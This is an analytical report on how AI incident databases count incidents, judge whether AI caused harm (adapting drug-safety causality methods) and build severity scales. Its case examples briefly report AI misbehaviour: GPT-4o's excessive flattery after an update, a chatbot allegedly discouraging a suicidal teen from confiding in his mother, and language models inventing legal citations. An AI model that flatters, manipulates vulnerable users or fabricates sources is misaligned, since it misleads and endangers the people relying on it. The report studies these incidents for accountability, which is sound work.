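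4. **Split.** A language model read the title, date and summary of every record in a cluster and divided them into groups, one for each incident. Two crashes of the same kind stayed apart, as did the same harm by different companies.
5. **Protect the editors' decisions.** The model could not merge two records from the AIID or AIAAIC during the split, because human editors had created them. Pairs of these records with a similarity of at least 0.3 went through a separate comparison. So did groups from different clusters that looked like two halves of one incident. Whenever the model judged a pair to be the same, it made the comparison twice more without seeing the earlier verdict, and the majority decided.
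6. **Name.** Each incident took the identifier of its AIID or AIAAIC record, or of its earliest record if it had neither.

The final list contains 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC supplied 2,872 and AIM the other 6,129. AIM's website listed about 18,000 entries that month, so most of them were excluded because they were hazards, were duplicates or involved no harm. Still, 68% of the final list comes from AIM alone, so no human editor decided where those incidents begin and end.

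The 45-day window suits news about a crash better than news about a court case. A lawsuit filed two years after a wrongful arrest would fall into a different cluster from the arrest. Unless the two records shared a link, only the comparisons in step 5 could join them.

### Duplicates and lost incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues told the model to keep records separate when it was unsure whether they described the same incident, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". The repeated comparisons in step 5 also favor keeping records separate, since merging a pair takes two verdicts and keeping it apart takes only one.

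Listing reports separately when in doubt is sensible for a public list. A later reader can spot and remove a duplicate, but an incident wrongly merged into another has no entry of its own to find. The total will tend to be too high, though, and the excess will probably fall mostly on famous companies, because an event covered by fifty newspapers leaves more stray records than one covered by a single local paper. Wrong merges are more likely among routine events, such as two minor robotaxi collisions in the same city in the same week.

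The two mistakes can cancel out in the total but still leave the counts for individual companies wrong. If a list of 100 true incidents has ten duplicates and ten lost incidents, the total is still 100, but one company may have several too many and another several too few. Small differences between categories are unreliable for the same reason. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that also groups news reports into incidents, lack of capability or robustness accounts for 19.78% of incidents, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.16%. A slightly stricter grouping rule could reverse that order.

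With few cases, one counting mistake can badly distort the result. If a product has been involved in one death and the list includes that death twice, the apparent death rate doubles. But an analyst with five cases has only ten pairs to compare and can read the original articles for every case, which nobody could do for 9,001 cases.

Software can also help earlier, when a new report arrives and an editor has to find the incident it belongs to. Russo and colleagues trained a model to turn texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then ranked existing incidents by their closeness to the report. They used 3,805 reports on 815 AIID incidents and set some aside for testing. The model placed the right incident among the top three 98% of the time when given the title and full text, and 77% of the time when given only the title. An older method that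 matches words did this 58% of the time on the full text.

Every report in this test belonged to a known incident, so there was always a correct match. Given a report of a new incident, the method would still list three known incidents, all of them wrong. It therefore saves an editor time in searching, but the editor still has to make the harder decision of whether the event is new.

### Entries that stand for thousands of people

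Even a list without duplicates can have one entry for a single death and another for a statistic about a whole population. Mengesha and colleagues encountered this when they searched for chatbot conversations about self-harm. Their software estimated that the two matching AIID entries for 2024 described two harms, while the twelve for 2025 described between 10,014 and 110,025.

Two of the twelve, neither of which describes an event, account for nearly all of that increase. One is based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on a review of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The table compares the growth from 2024 to 2025 under different units.

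| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AIID entries about an individual | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| Harms that the AIID entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| AIM individual cases, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

The three AIM cases for 2025 involve four harms, so counting cases gives a different total from counting harms. When the researchers kept only individual cases, both databases showed the same threefold growth. That agreement is weak evidence, because the numbers are tiny and both databases may include some of the same cases.

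A database could avoid much of this confusion by storing the number of people harmed as a range in its own field and by marking entries that describe a population. An analyst could then count events and people separately. Without such a field, the analyst has to read the entries to tell the two counts apart.

### Three rules for small, repeated harms

Some systems cause small harms very often, and whether anyone reacts can depend on what counts as one incident. The simplest rule is to count and assess each harm separately. This records every victim, but if no single harm is severe, none will reach the threshold for a response.

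European Union rules for financial firms sometimes count several smaller incidents as one major incident. The rule is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which the European Commission adopted under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a law on computer failures at banks and other financial firms. It applies if the incidents have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and jointly meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, although the smallest are exempt.

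Suppose a large bank's payment service fails three times in five months because of the same software fault. Each failure lasts three hours and locks out 40,000 different customers. An incident that affects a critical service normally has to cross two thresholds to be major. Each failure crosses the threshold of two hours of downtime, but not the threshold of 100,000 affected customers. Together the three failures affect 120,000 customers, so the bank has to report them as one major incident. The Commission reasons that repeated failures with one cause can reveal a serious weakness in how a firm manages its risks.

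Grouping works less well for an ongoing harm that is spread over many people and has no clear start or end. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call this a standing condition. Unlike a hazard, it is already doing harm. The paper's main example is psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

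Incident-reporting rules handle ongoing harm badly. If it counts as an incident, the alert is permanent and people learn to ignore it, but if it doesn't count, nobody has to respond. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying how banks handle fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month, so it sets a tolerance and escalates when losses exceed it. For AI, an unusual change in how common or severe the harm is, or in whom it affects, would trigger escalation.

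This requires companies to agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, then set tolerances. OpenAI publishes figures on signs of mental illness, and Anthropic publishes figures on conversations that could weaken a user's judgement. The two sets of figures can't be combined, and both come from occasional studies.

### Sexual deepfakes under each rule

Mass-produced sexual deepfakes show how far the three rules can diverge. Thousands of users of Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, acted without coordination to make sexualised images of real people, some of them minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite figures of about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. The AIID lists the episode as incident 1329.

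Under the first rule, each image is an incident. At the peak rate, users made more images in sixteen minutes than the AIID had incidents in September 2026. The editor would also have to choose whether to count images, the people in them or the users who made them, since one user could make fifty images of one classmate. Gomez and colleagues judge that a single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale, too low to trigger escalation in the framework they were testing. Counting each image is still useful because a person who wants an image removed, or wants to sue, needs a record of that image.

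Grouping by root cause turns the whole Grok episode into one incident if the cause is a feature with weak safeguards, but into thousands if the cause is each user's decision to abuse someone. The episode would meet DORA's requirement of two occurrences within six months almost immediately, so the count depends on which cause is chosen. An editor who groups by company would count deepfakes from ten different apps as ten incidents, while one who groups by the underlying technology would count them as one. Gomez and colleagues assessed the Grok images as one cluster and judged that the pattern as a whole reached level 4 or 5. However, a single entry looks the same whether users made seven thousand images or seven million, unless someone records the number.

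The third rule depends on whether the rate has changed. Suppose a platform usually finds 2,000 sexual deepfakes a week and has agreed to alert a regulator if the number passes 3,000. At Grok's peak rate, the number would have passed 3,000 in under half an hour. Mengesha and colleagues consider sexual deepfakes common enough that researchers should measure them with population surveys and platform data instead of incident reports. A baseline rate would need those same sources.

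The burst of deepfakes from Grok is best counted as one incident, recorded with the number of images and victims, because it came from one product and had a clear peak. The steady flow of deepfakes from many other tools is better described as a standing condition. A single case from either group could still deserve its own entry, for instance if a pupil left her school because of the images and a court heard her case.

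Watching for changes also has a weakness, because it treats the starting rate as normal. If the number of deepfakes in the example grew by 10% a year, it would take five years to pass 3,000 a week. If the regulator reset the baseline every January, that growth would never trigger an alert.

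## Judging whether the AI system caused the harm

After editors agree on what counts as one incident, they must still judge whether the AI system contributed to the harm. Drug safety specialists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When a patient develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic, the cause may be the drug or the infection it was prescribed to treat.

### How drug safety assesses one patient

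To judge whether a drug caused a reaction, an assessor first checks that the reaction followed the drug after a plausible interval. Then the assessor looks for other causes, such as the patient's illness or another medicine, and checks whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug. If it also came back when the patient took the drug again, that is strong evidence that the drug caused it, although doctors seldom restart a drug on purpose after a dangerous reaction. Penicillin often causes rashes, so a rash after penicillin is easier to attribute to the drug than a reaction nobody has reported before.

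Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, describe two common ways to judge from this evidence whether a drug caused a reaction. One comes from the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), a Swedish centre that collects reports of suspected drug reactions from around the world. The assessor considers all the evidence together and picks one of six WHO-UMC categories.

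| Category | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible, no other disease or drug explains the event, it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and it is a specific, recognised reaction. It returned on restarting, if that test was necessary. |
| Probable | The timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the event eased when the patient stopped the drug. |
| Possible | The timing is reasonable, but another disease or drug could also explain the event. |
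| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations. |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more information and is waiting for it. |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it. |

The other method is a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, giving 0 when the answer is unknown.

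| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient restarted the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
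| Did a test find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 |
| Was it worse at a higher dose or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug was the definite cause, 5 to 8 the probable cause, 1 to 4 a possible cause, and 0 or less a doubtful one. Suppose the antibiotic is known to cause rashes, the rash followed the drug and faded when the patient stopped taking it, a doctor saw the rash, and nothing else explains it. The score is 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7, so the antibiotic is the probable cause. If a virus could also have caused the rash, the last 2 becomes −1 and the score falls to 4, which makes the antibiotic only a possible cause.

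### How far assessors agree

Assessors can still disagree when they answer fixed questions instead of making a general judgement. The Liverpool tool arranges a modified version of Naranjo's questions in a flowchart. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors used it on 37 published case reports and reached a kappa of 0.43. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

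Mouton and colleagues then tried the flowchart on 48 cases from South African hospitals. Two of their four experienced raters assessed each case with the flowchart, and the other two used the WHO-UMC categories. The pair using the flowchart agreed exactly on 22 cases (kappa 0.27), and the pair using the categories agreed on 34 (kappa 0.61). Both kappas are imprecise with so few cases, but agreement was higher with the categories, which are the looser method.

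One source of disagreement was how likely it was that the patient's underlying disease explained the event. The two clinicians answered "low" 17 times out of 27, while the two pharmacists did so 7 times out of 28. One rater also leaned towards "probable" and another towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. Results also vary with the method, as Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) found in *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* when they had four judges apply ten methods to the same 44 hospital cases.

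Editors who classify AI incidents will probably do worse. These raters had medical records and years of training, and they were judging drugs that researchers had already studied in controlled trials.

### Translating the criteria to AI

Unlike a drug, which acts on the body directly, an AI system usually produces an output, such as a text or a face match, and the harm follows only after someone reads it or acts on it. An editor therefore has to examine both whether the system produced the output and whether the output led to the harm.

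| Criterion | Question for an AI incident | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Did the output come before the decision that led to the harm? | Time-stamped logs, and a record of when people decided |
| Other causes | Could a person, ordinary software or an existing problem explain the harm? | Edit histories, and records of who saw the output, what else they knew and whether they could overrule it |
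| Stopping | Did the errors end when the company withdrew or changed the system? | Dated model versions, and error rates before and after the change |
| Restarting | Does the same output recur under the same conditions? | The full prompt and earlier conversation, the model version and its settings |
| Prior knowledge | Do such systems often fail in this way? | Test results and well-documented earlier incidents |
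| Dose | Was the harm greater with heavier use? | Usage records |

Sometimes a company carries out the stopping test by accident. Ezell and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-4o model became excessively flattering after an update in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and the flattery eased. This is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour. The second link, between the flattery and harm to a particular user, needs separate evidence.

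Resending a prompt to an AI system is easier than restarting a patient's treatment, because it hurts nobody. But the company may have retired the model. Even if the model is still available, an investigator has to replay the incident many times, because the same prompt can produce different answers. The investigator also needs the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, because the cause may not appear in the user's messages. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company attributed to a change in the system prompt.

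A tool failure can also look like a model error. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that looks up a shopper's past orders before offering advice. If the lookup fails because the order system limits the number of requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. This looks like a model error from the conversation alone, but a record of the failed lookup would point to the order system.

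### Present, contributing or necessary

Databases often fail to distinguish between three claims of different strength: that an AI system was present, that it contributed to the harm, and that the harm would not have happened without it. For example, police might arrest a man for a robbery he did not commit. If they ran a photo through face recognition software at some point in the case, an AI system was present. If a detective put the man in a photo line-up because of the match, the system contributed. If police would never have found him without the match, it was necessary for the arrest.

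One of these claims can be true while another is false. A detective may never have opened the search result, in which case the system was present but had no effect on the arrest. Or the match may have persuaded the detective, but a witness who knew the man had also named him, and that would have led to his arrest anyway. In that case, the system contributed to the arrest but was not necessary for it.

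A human decision between the AI system's output and the harm does not break the causal link. The detective could have checked the man's alibi, which would have prevented the arrest. But the false match and the failure to check can both be necessary for the same arrest.

Whether the AI was necessary for the harm also depends on what would have replaced it. For the AI scribe in incident 1695, the natural comparison is a doctor typing her own notes. For a robotaxi crash, it could be a human driver, a better robotaxi or no journey. If another car hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light, the robotaxi was necessary for the collision only in that it was there, and a human driver would probably have been hit too. An editor who claims that AI was necessary should name the comparison.

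The official definitions leave the AI system's role in the harm open to interpretation. The AIID's founder first described an incident as one in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly caused" harm. Sidhu and colleagues quote the current wording, which covers an "alleged" harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated". "Alleged" means that someone has made the claim, and inclusion in the database doesn't confirm it. "Implicated" is vaguer. It suggests that the system contributed, but a reader could take it to mean anything from mere presence to full responsibility.

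The OECD and the EU AI Act require the AI system to have "directly or indirectly" led to the harm. This is a causal claim, so the system's presence alone is not enough. "Indirectly" allows for human decisions between the system and the harm, and the term has no obvious limit. An entry on the OECD site covers students who cheated in exams with AI-equipped smart glasses. Its machine-written explanation describes a misuse of AI "leading to direct harm" to the fairness of exams, but does not address whether the students would otherwise have cheated with a hidden phone.

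The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, one of the classification schemes that the AIID hosts, also has labels for certainty. Annotators record what a system was for, which technology it used and what technical failure occurred, and they mark each entry as "known" or "potential". For a false face match, an annotator might enter face recognition as a known goal and unrepresentative training data as a potential failure. The labels show how certain the annotator is about each part of the system's description, so a failure can be marked "known" even if nobody knows whether it led to the harm.

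### A suicide after long chatbot use

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. In its reply that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It said that his chat history showed he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

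Both sides accept that he used ChatGPT, so its presence is certain. Naranjo's questions are of little use in judging whether it caused his death. The death came after the conversations (+2), other causes could explain it (−1), and official records confirm it (+1). Nobody can test what would have happened if he had stopped using the chatbot, and the remaining questions do not apply or have unknown answers. The total is 2, which counts as "possible". A chatbot that had only urged him to call a helpline would also score 2, because none of the ten questions is about what the chatbot wrote. Even in medicine, the raters in the South African study were unsure how to proceed with the Liverpool flowchart when a patient had died.

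The answer also depends on which harm the editor means. If it is the suicidal thoughts, OpenAI says they began before his first conversation with the chatbot, and that timing counts against the chatbot as the original cause. If it is the death, the editor needs to know whether particular replies changed what he did. It would be strong evidence that they did if the log showed he planned to tell a parent and dropped the plan after the chatbot advised against it. An editor would need to read the whole log, because each side has chosen which parts to describe.

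It is harder still to tell whether he would have lived without the chatbot, and even a good study of many users could not settle it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among people with a history of suicidal thoughts, 20 in 100,000 of those who don't use chatbots die by suicide in a year, compared with 30 in 100,000 of those who do, and that the two groups are otherwise alike. At least ten of those 30 deaths would not have happened that year without chatbots, and the number could be higher if chatbots also prevented some deaths. But the study could not identify which of the 30 deaths these were.

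Based on the public accounts, "possible" is a fair label for both contribution and necessity. A court's finding might change that if both sides had examined the full log, but a settlement would not, because companies settle for many reasons.

### Fictitious citations in Nebraska

Even a court ruling may leave open whether AI was involved, because the court may not need to decide that. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in State v. Smith, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain them, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" the section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, without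 determining where the citations came from.

The LLM Production Incident Tracker, run by the company Axis Intelligence, nevertheless included the case among its 48 incidents. Its entry reported the denial accurately but listed generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's rules exclude rulings that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The rules also describe an automated check that must produce an exact quotation from the source. Such a check can confirm that "AI" appears in a ruling, even when the sentence is a denial. It is unclear whether this check, other software or a human editor let the case through.

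The lawyer's denial, taken literally, covers only the writing of the section. She or a colleague could still have used an AI tool for research, so the denial does not rule out AI. The draft's edit history and the search records from her legal database could provide more evidence.

The Nebraska Supreme Court had heard a similar denial earlier, in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal from March 2026. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen, the wrong draft and careless copying from a legal database. The justices accepted that careless copying might explain a handful of slightly wrong references, but not the invented quotations and cases. They found that his story about the wrong draft "lacks credibility". Yet they made no finding that he had used AI. Lawyers have to check their citations however they produced them, so the analysis was the same "regardless of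 whether AI was used".

The ruling called the material "potentially AI-generated", but Nebraska Public Media's headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026), left out "potentially". An editor who worked from the headline would have recorded the AI's involvement as a fact.

Even so, the evidence for AI was much stronger here than in State v. Smith. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) reports 57 errors in 63 citations. Language models are known to invent realistic citations and quotations, and the court had rejected the lawyer's main alternative explanations. "Probable" would have been a reasonable label for the presence of AI on the day of the ruling. Divorce.law (2026) reports that a suspension order against the lawyer followed on 16 April. Before changing the label,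 an editor should check whether the disciplinary record establishes how he produced the citations.

If AI wrote the false citations, it almost certainly contributed to the court's decision to strike the brief and dismiss the appeal. But the husband might have lost even with a sound brief. The court checked the case for plain error anyway and found none, although a sound brief would have entitled him to a fuller review.

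### What to publish when the evidence is thin

An editor can use the WHO-UMC terms to label each of the three causal claims separately, as the table does for the cases above. These labels concern the cause of the event, while the levels in a case definition show how well the evidence establishes that the event happened.

| Case | AI was present | AI contributed | Harm would not have happened without AI | Harm |
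|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe, incident 1695 | Probable | Probable | Probable, compared with a doctor's own notes | False drug use in a medical record; distress |
| Adam Raine | Certain | Possible | Possible, compared with no chatbot | Death |
| State v. Smith | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Court struck two citations and the related arguments |
| Prososki v. Regan, on the day of the ruling | Probable | Probable | Probable, compared with a lawyer's own research | Court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal |

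State v. Smith should be labeled "conditional" because the disciplinary inquiry may still discover where the citations came from. The editor should set a date to check on the inquiry, and change the label to "unassessable" if it ends without an answer. The scribe case is rated only "probable" because nobody has published the audio.

Any severity grade should depend only on the last column, which describes the harm in words. The death is the most severe harm in the table, but the claim that it would not have happened without AI is among the least certain. If an editor lowered its severity because of that doubt, someone searching for fatal incidents would miss it. It would also be a mistake to treat a causal claim as stronger because the harm is severe. Drug regulators keep severity and causation separate by accepting reports of deaths that a drug may have caused, without waiting for proof.

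Each label needs a short explanation of who made the claim and what evidence supports it. For State v. Smith, it could read: "The court found two fictitious citations. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write the section, and the court did not determine their origin." The tracker's entry included most of these facts, but anyone who filtered its data by AI system would have seen only "generative AI".

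Two people should assign the labels separately. In *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions*, a geriatrician and a pharmacist did this with the WHO-UMC categories, discussed every case they disagreed on, and took any remaining disputes to a third expert. They counted "possible" cases as drug reactions, along with probable and certain ones. Including "possible" cases in a count of deaths caused by chatbots would badly inflate it.

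Totals should therefore show how many cases have each label. If a database held twelve deaths after chatbot use, its editors could report that the chatbot probably contributed to one, possibly contributed to eight, and that they could not assess the other three. The eight possible cases would not prove that the chatbot contributed to any death, but together they may justify further investigation. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that the centre's staff typically need more than one report to identify a safety signal. They assess a series of similar cases using criteria proposed by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill in 1965. These include how consistently the harm appears and whether it increases with the dose.

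## Building a severity scale

When editors describe harm only in words, readers cannot easily find the worst incidents in a database or see whether bad ones are becoming more common. A severity scale sorts the descriptions into levels. Nearly all such scales are ordinal, meaning the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Whoever writes a scale has to decide whether to grade the harm that happened or the harm that could have happened, and whether to give an incident one level or a level for each type of harm. They also have to decide whether to use words or numbers, and how to compare a slight harm to many people with a grave harm to one.

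### Scales in other fields

Other fields have made these choices differently, because they use their scales for different work.

| Scale | What someone rates | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| KABCO (US road crashes) | The injury to each person in a crash | K killed, A incapacitating injury, B lesser injury, C possible injury, O property damage only |
| CTCAE (side effects in cancer drug trials) | One side effect in one patient | 1 mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening, 5 death |
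| INES (nuclear events) | One event at a nuclear site or with radioactive material | 0 to 7 |
| DORA (computer failures at EU financial firms) | One failure, or several with the same cause | Major or not major |

Police officers assign KABCO injury codes, often at the roadside, so the codes rely on what an officer can see. A crash usually gets the code of the most severely injured person. CTCAE, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events, has separate criteria for each of several hundred side effects. Doctors using it grade depression partly by whether the patient can still shop and manage money and, at a higher grade, by whether they can still wash and dress.

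Most ordinal scales don't have steps of a known size, but the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) was designed so that each level is about ten times as severe as the one below.

DORA only sets thresholds for when a failure counts as major, rather than grading severity in several levels. Besides 100,000 affected customers and two hours of downtime, Gomez and colleagues list 10% of users, a duration of 24 hours, costs above €100,000, and effects in at least two EU countries. The officials who set these thresholds made a rough judgement about how many locked-out customers are as bad as an hour of downtime, so firms don't have to.

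### Harm that happened and harm that nearly did

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote an early severity scale for AI incidents in 2021, and its staff applied the scale to 100 entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The definitions are on the database's *CSETv0* page.

| Level | Harm to people | Other harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None listed | Minor inconvenience or expense, easy to remedy |
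| Minor | None listed | Limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths | A material effect on finances, property, society, politics or civil liberties |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries | Significant disruption, at least regional or national |
| Critical | Many deaths | Serious national or global disruption |

Every level above negligible also covers harm that almost happened. If a worker cuts the power to a robot just before it crushes a colleague, the incident is rated severe, as it would be if the colleague had died. A count of severe incidents therefore includes both deaths and near misses. CSET's staff recorded in a separate field whether harm had occurred, and marked 41 incidents as harmful, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. For nearly half the entries, a reader cannot tell whether the level describes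 harm that happened or harm that almost happened.

The ratings also look inconsistent. The definitions class any death as severe, and the staff recorded deaths in eight incidents. But they rated only six of the 100 incidents as severe, and at most one can be critical, so at least one fatal incident must have a lower rating or none.

CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) later distinguished events in which harm definitely occurred from near misses, and left severity to a future version of the framework.

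Leaving out potential harm can also make a severity rating misleading. In early 2026, security researchers took under three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for software. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm 2 or 3 on a five-level scale and the harm attackers could have done 4 or 5, so a regulator who looked only at actual harm would have had little reason to read the case.

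Potential harm is hard to rate because an imaginative rater can argue that almost any incident could have killed someone. INES limits this by basing the rating on which safety barriers were left, and it caps events that released no radioactivity at level 3. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs power station in Spain released none but still reached level 3 because it disabled several safety systems. An editor of AI incidents could limit speculation in a similar way by changing only whatever stopped the harm. For example, the editor could suppose that the worker failed to reach the robot's switch, or that criminals found the Moltbook database before the researchers did. The editor would then estimate separately how likely that was.

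A near miss can also cause a small actual harm. The OECD's monitor lists a ride in a Tesla Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, that reportedly ran red lights and braked for obstacles that did not exist. According to the monitor's machine-written explanation, the ride counts as an incident partly because the passenger felt fear and worry. By that reasoning, any near miss that frightens someone is an incident. An editor with a single severity field would have to rate either the fright that occurred or the death that could have occurred, but the record should include both.

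### The MIT scale

The AI Incident Tracker at MIT took its types of harm from CSET's later work and added numerical severity ratings. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, the current version has thirteen types, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten are the original types, and the tracker's developers added the other three: psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which is damage to people's ability to tell what is true.

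A full table of thresholds for the original ten comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each level by 2030. The research group MIT FutureTech publishes the table they used and credits CSET and Simon Mylius, who built the tracker. The tracker's own thresholds may differ in places. Four of the ten columns are enough to show how the scale works.

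| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None to limited restrictions |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands |
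| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy | Complete abolition of rights |

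The levels for deaths are very wide. One death and 99 deaths are both level 3, so a product that killed one person last year and ninety this year would keep the same rating. The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX (incident 3 in the AIID) killed 346 people and belong in level 4, as does any event that kills 900,000.

The scale is also coarse for injuries. "Casualties" often includes the injured, but level 2 already covers severe injuries without a death, so level 3 presumably means deaths. A broken wrist and permanent paralysis could then both be level 2. The accident at the Amazon warehouse, where bear repellent sent 24 workers to hospital, could also be level 2. Two of the five levels are for events with at least 100 deaths, which are very rare in incident databases. The scale therefore suits experts forecasting catastrophes better than editors sorting robotaxi collisions.

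A loss of $40 billion has no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. The property damage column has the same gap. The gap probably arose when someone raised the threshold for catastrophe without extending the level below it.

The lowest rating, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. The AI scribe incident would be rated 1 for physical harm if the patient came to no harm, if she had a trivial reaction to a changed prescription, or if the journalist never asked. Patient-safety specialists avoid part of this problem by separating no harm from mild harm. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, a 2026 study of how chatbots repeat doctors' mistakes, used the World Health Organization's classes of harm: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. The study quotes a definition of the "death" class that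 includes deaths the incident caused or brought forward "on the balance of probabilities". That wording builds a judgement about causation into the severity scale, which an incident database should avoid.

### Numbers, words and examples

Numerical thresholds are easy to check, but they measure only what their authors chose to count. The privacy column counts people, so a leak of two million email addresses is level 4, while a leak that gives one woman's new address to her violent ex-husband is level 2. In the rights column, a man who spends a month in jail after a false face match has suffered more than "limited restrictions", but levels 2 and 3 are for violations that affect thousands, so no level fits his case.

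CSET's vaguer wording fits his case better. The arrest had a material effect on his civil liberties, so it is rated moderate. Wording like this can cover a case that nobody foresaw, but raters will disagree more about what "material" means.

Worked examples are a compromise between the two. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates unsafe answers that chatbots give to patients on a scale from 0 to 5, with descriptions of levels 1, 3 and 5 for each kind of risk. Among treatment instructions, telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting a saline rinse from the pharmacy is a 1. The rater, in this case a language model, can choose 2 or 4 when an answer falls between two descriptions. Editors of incident databases could use well-known cases as examples in the same way, and the month in jail would be a good one to rate in advance.

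### One level or thirteen

Rating each type of harm separately avoids scoring a death and a data breach on the same scale. Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that the tracker's levels are meant for comparing incidents within one type of harm. He does not claim that the levels are equivalent across types, so a level 3 for privacy need not be as bad as a level 3 for physical harm.

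People who use the data still want a single number. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* charts each incident's highest rating in any category, and participants in the expert survey were likewise told to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible. The medical scale also uses the highest level, because ordinal levels cannot be added up. It separately counts how many kinds of risk are present.

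Taking the highest level avoids adding levels, but it still compares them across types of harm, which Mylius warns against. The thresholds then act as exchange rates between deaths and money. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, so both equate a death with $1 million. Level 5 starts at just over a million deaths or $100 billion, which is about $100,000 per death. US transport officials value a life at more than $10 million when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. California's threshold for catastrophic risk implies about $20 million per death or serious injury.

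Severity levels described in words are even harder to compare with those defined by numbers. Saeri and colleagues concede that "authoritarian lock-in", level 5 for democratic norms, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. An expert could give a risk that probability because a $100 billion loss seems plausible, without expecting a million deaths from any of the risks. Saeri and colleagues add that small changes to the thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line.

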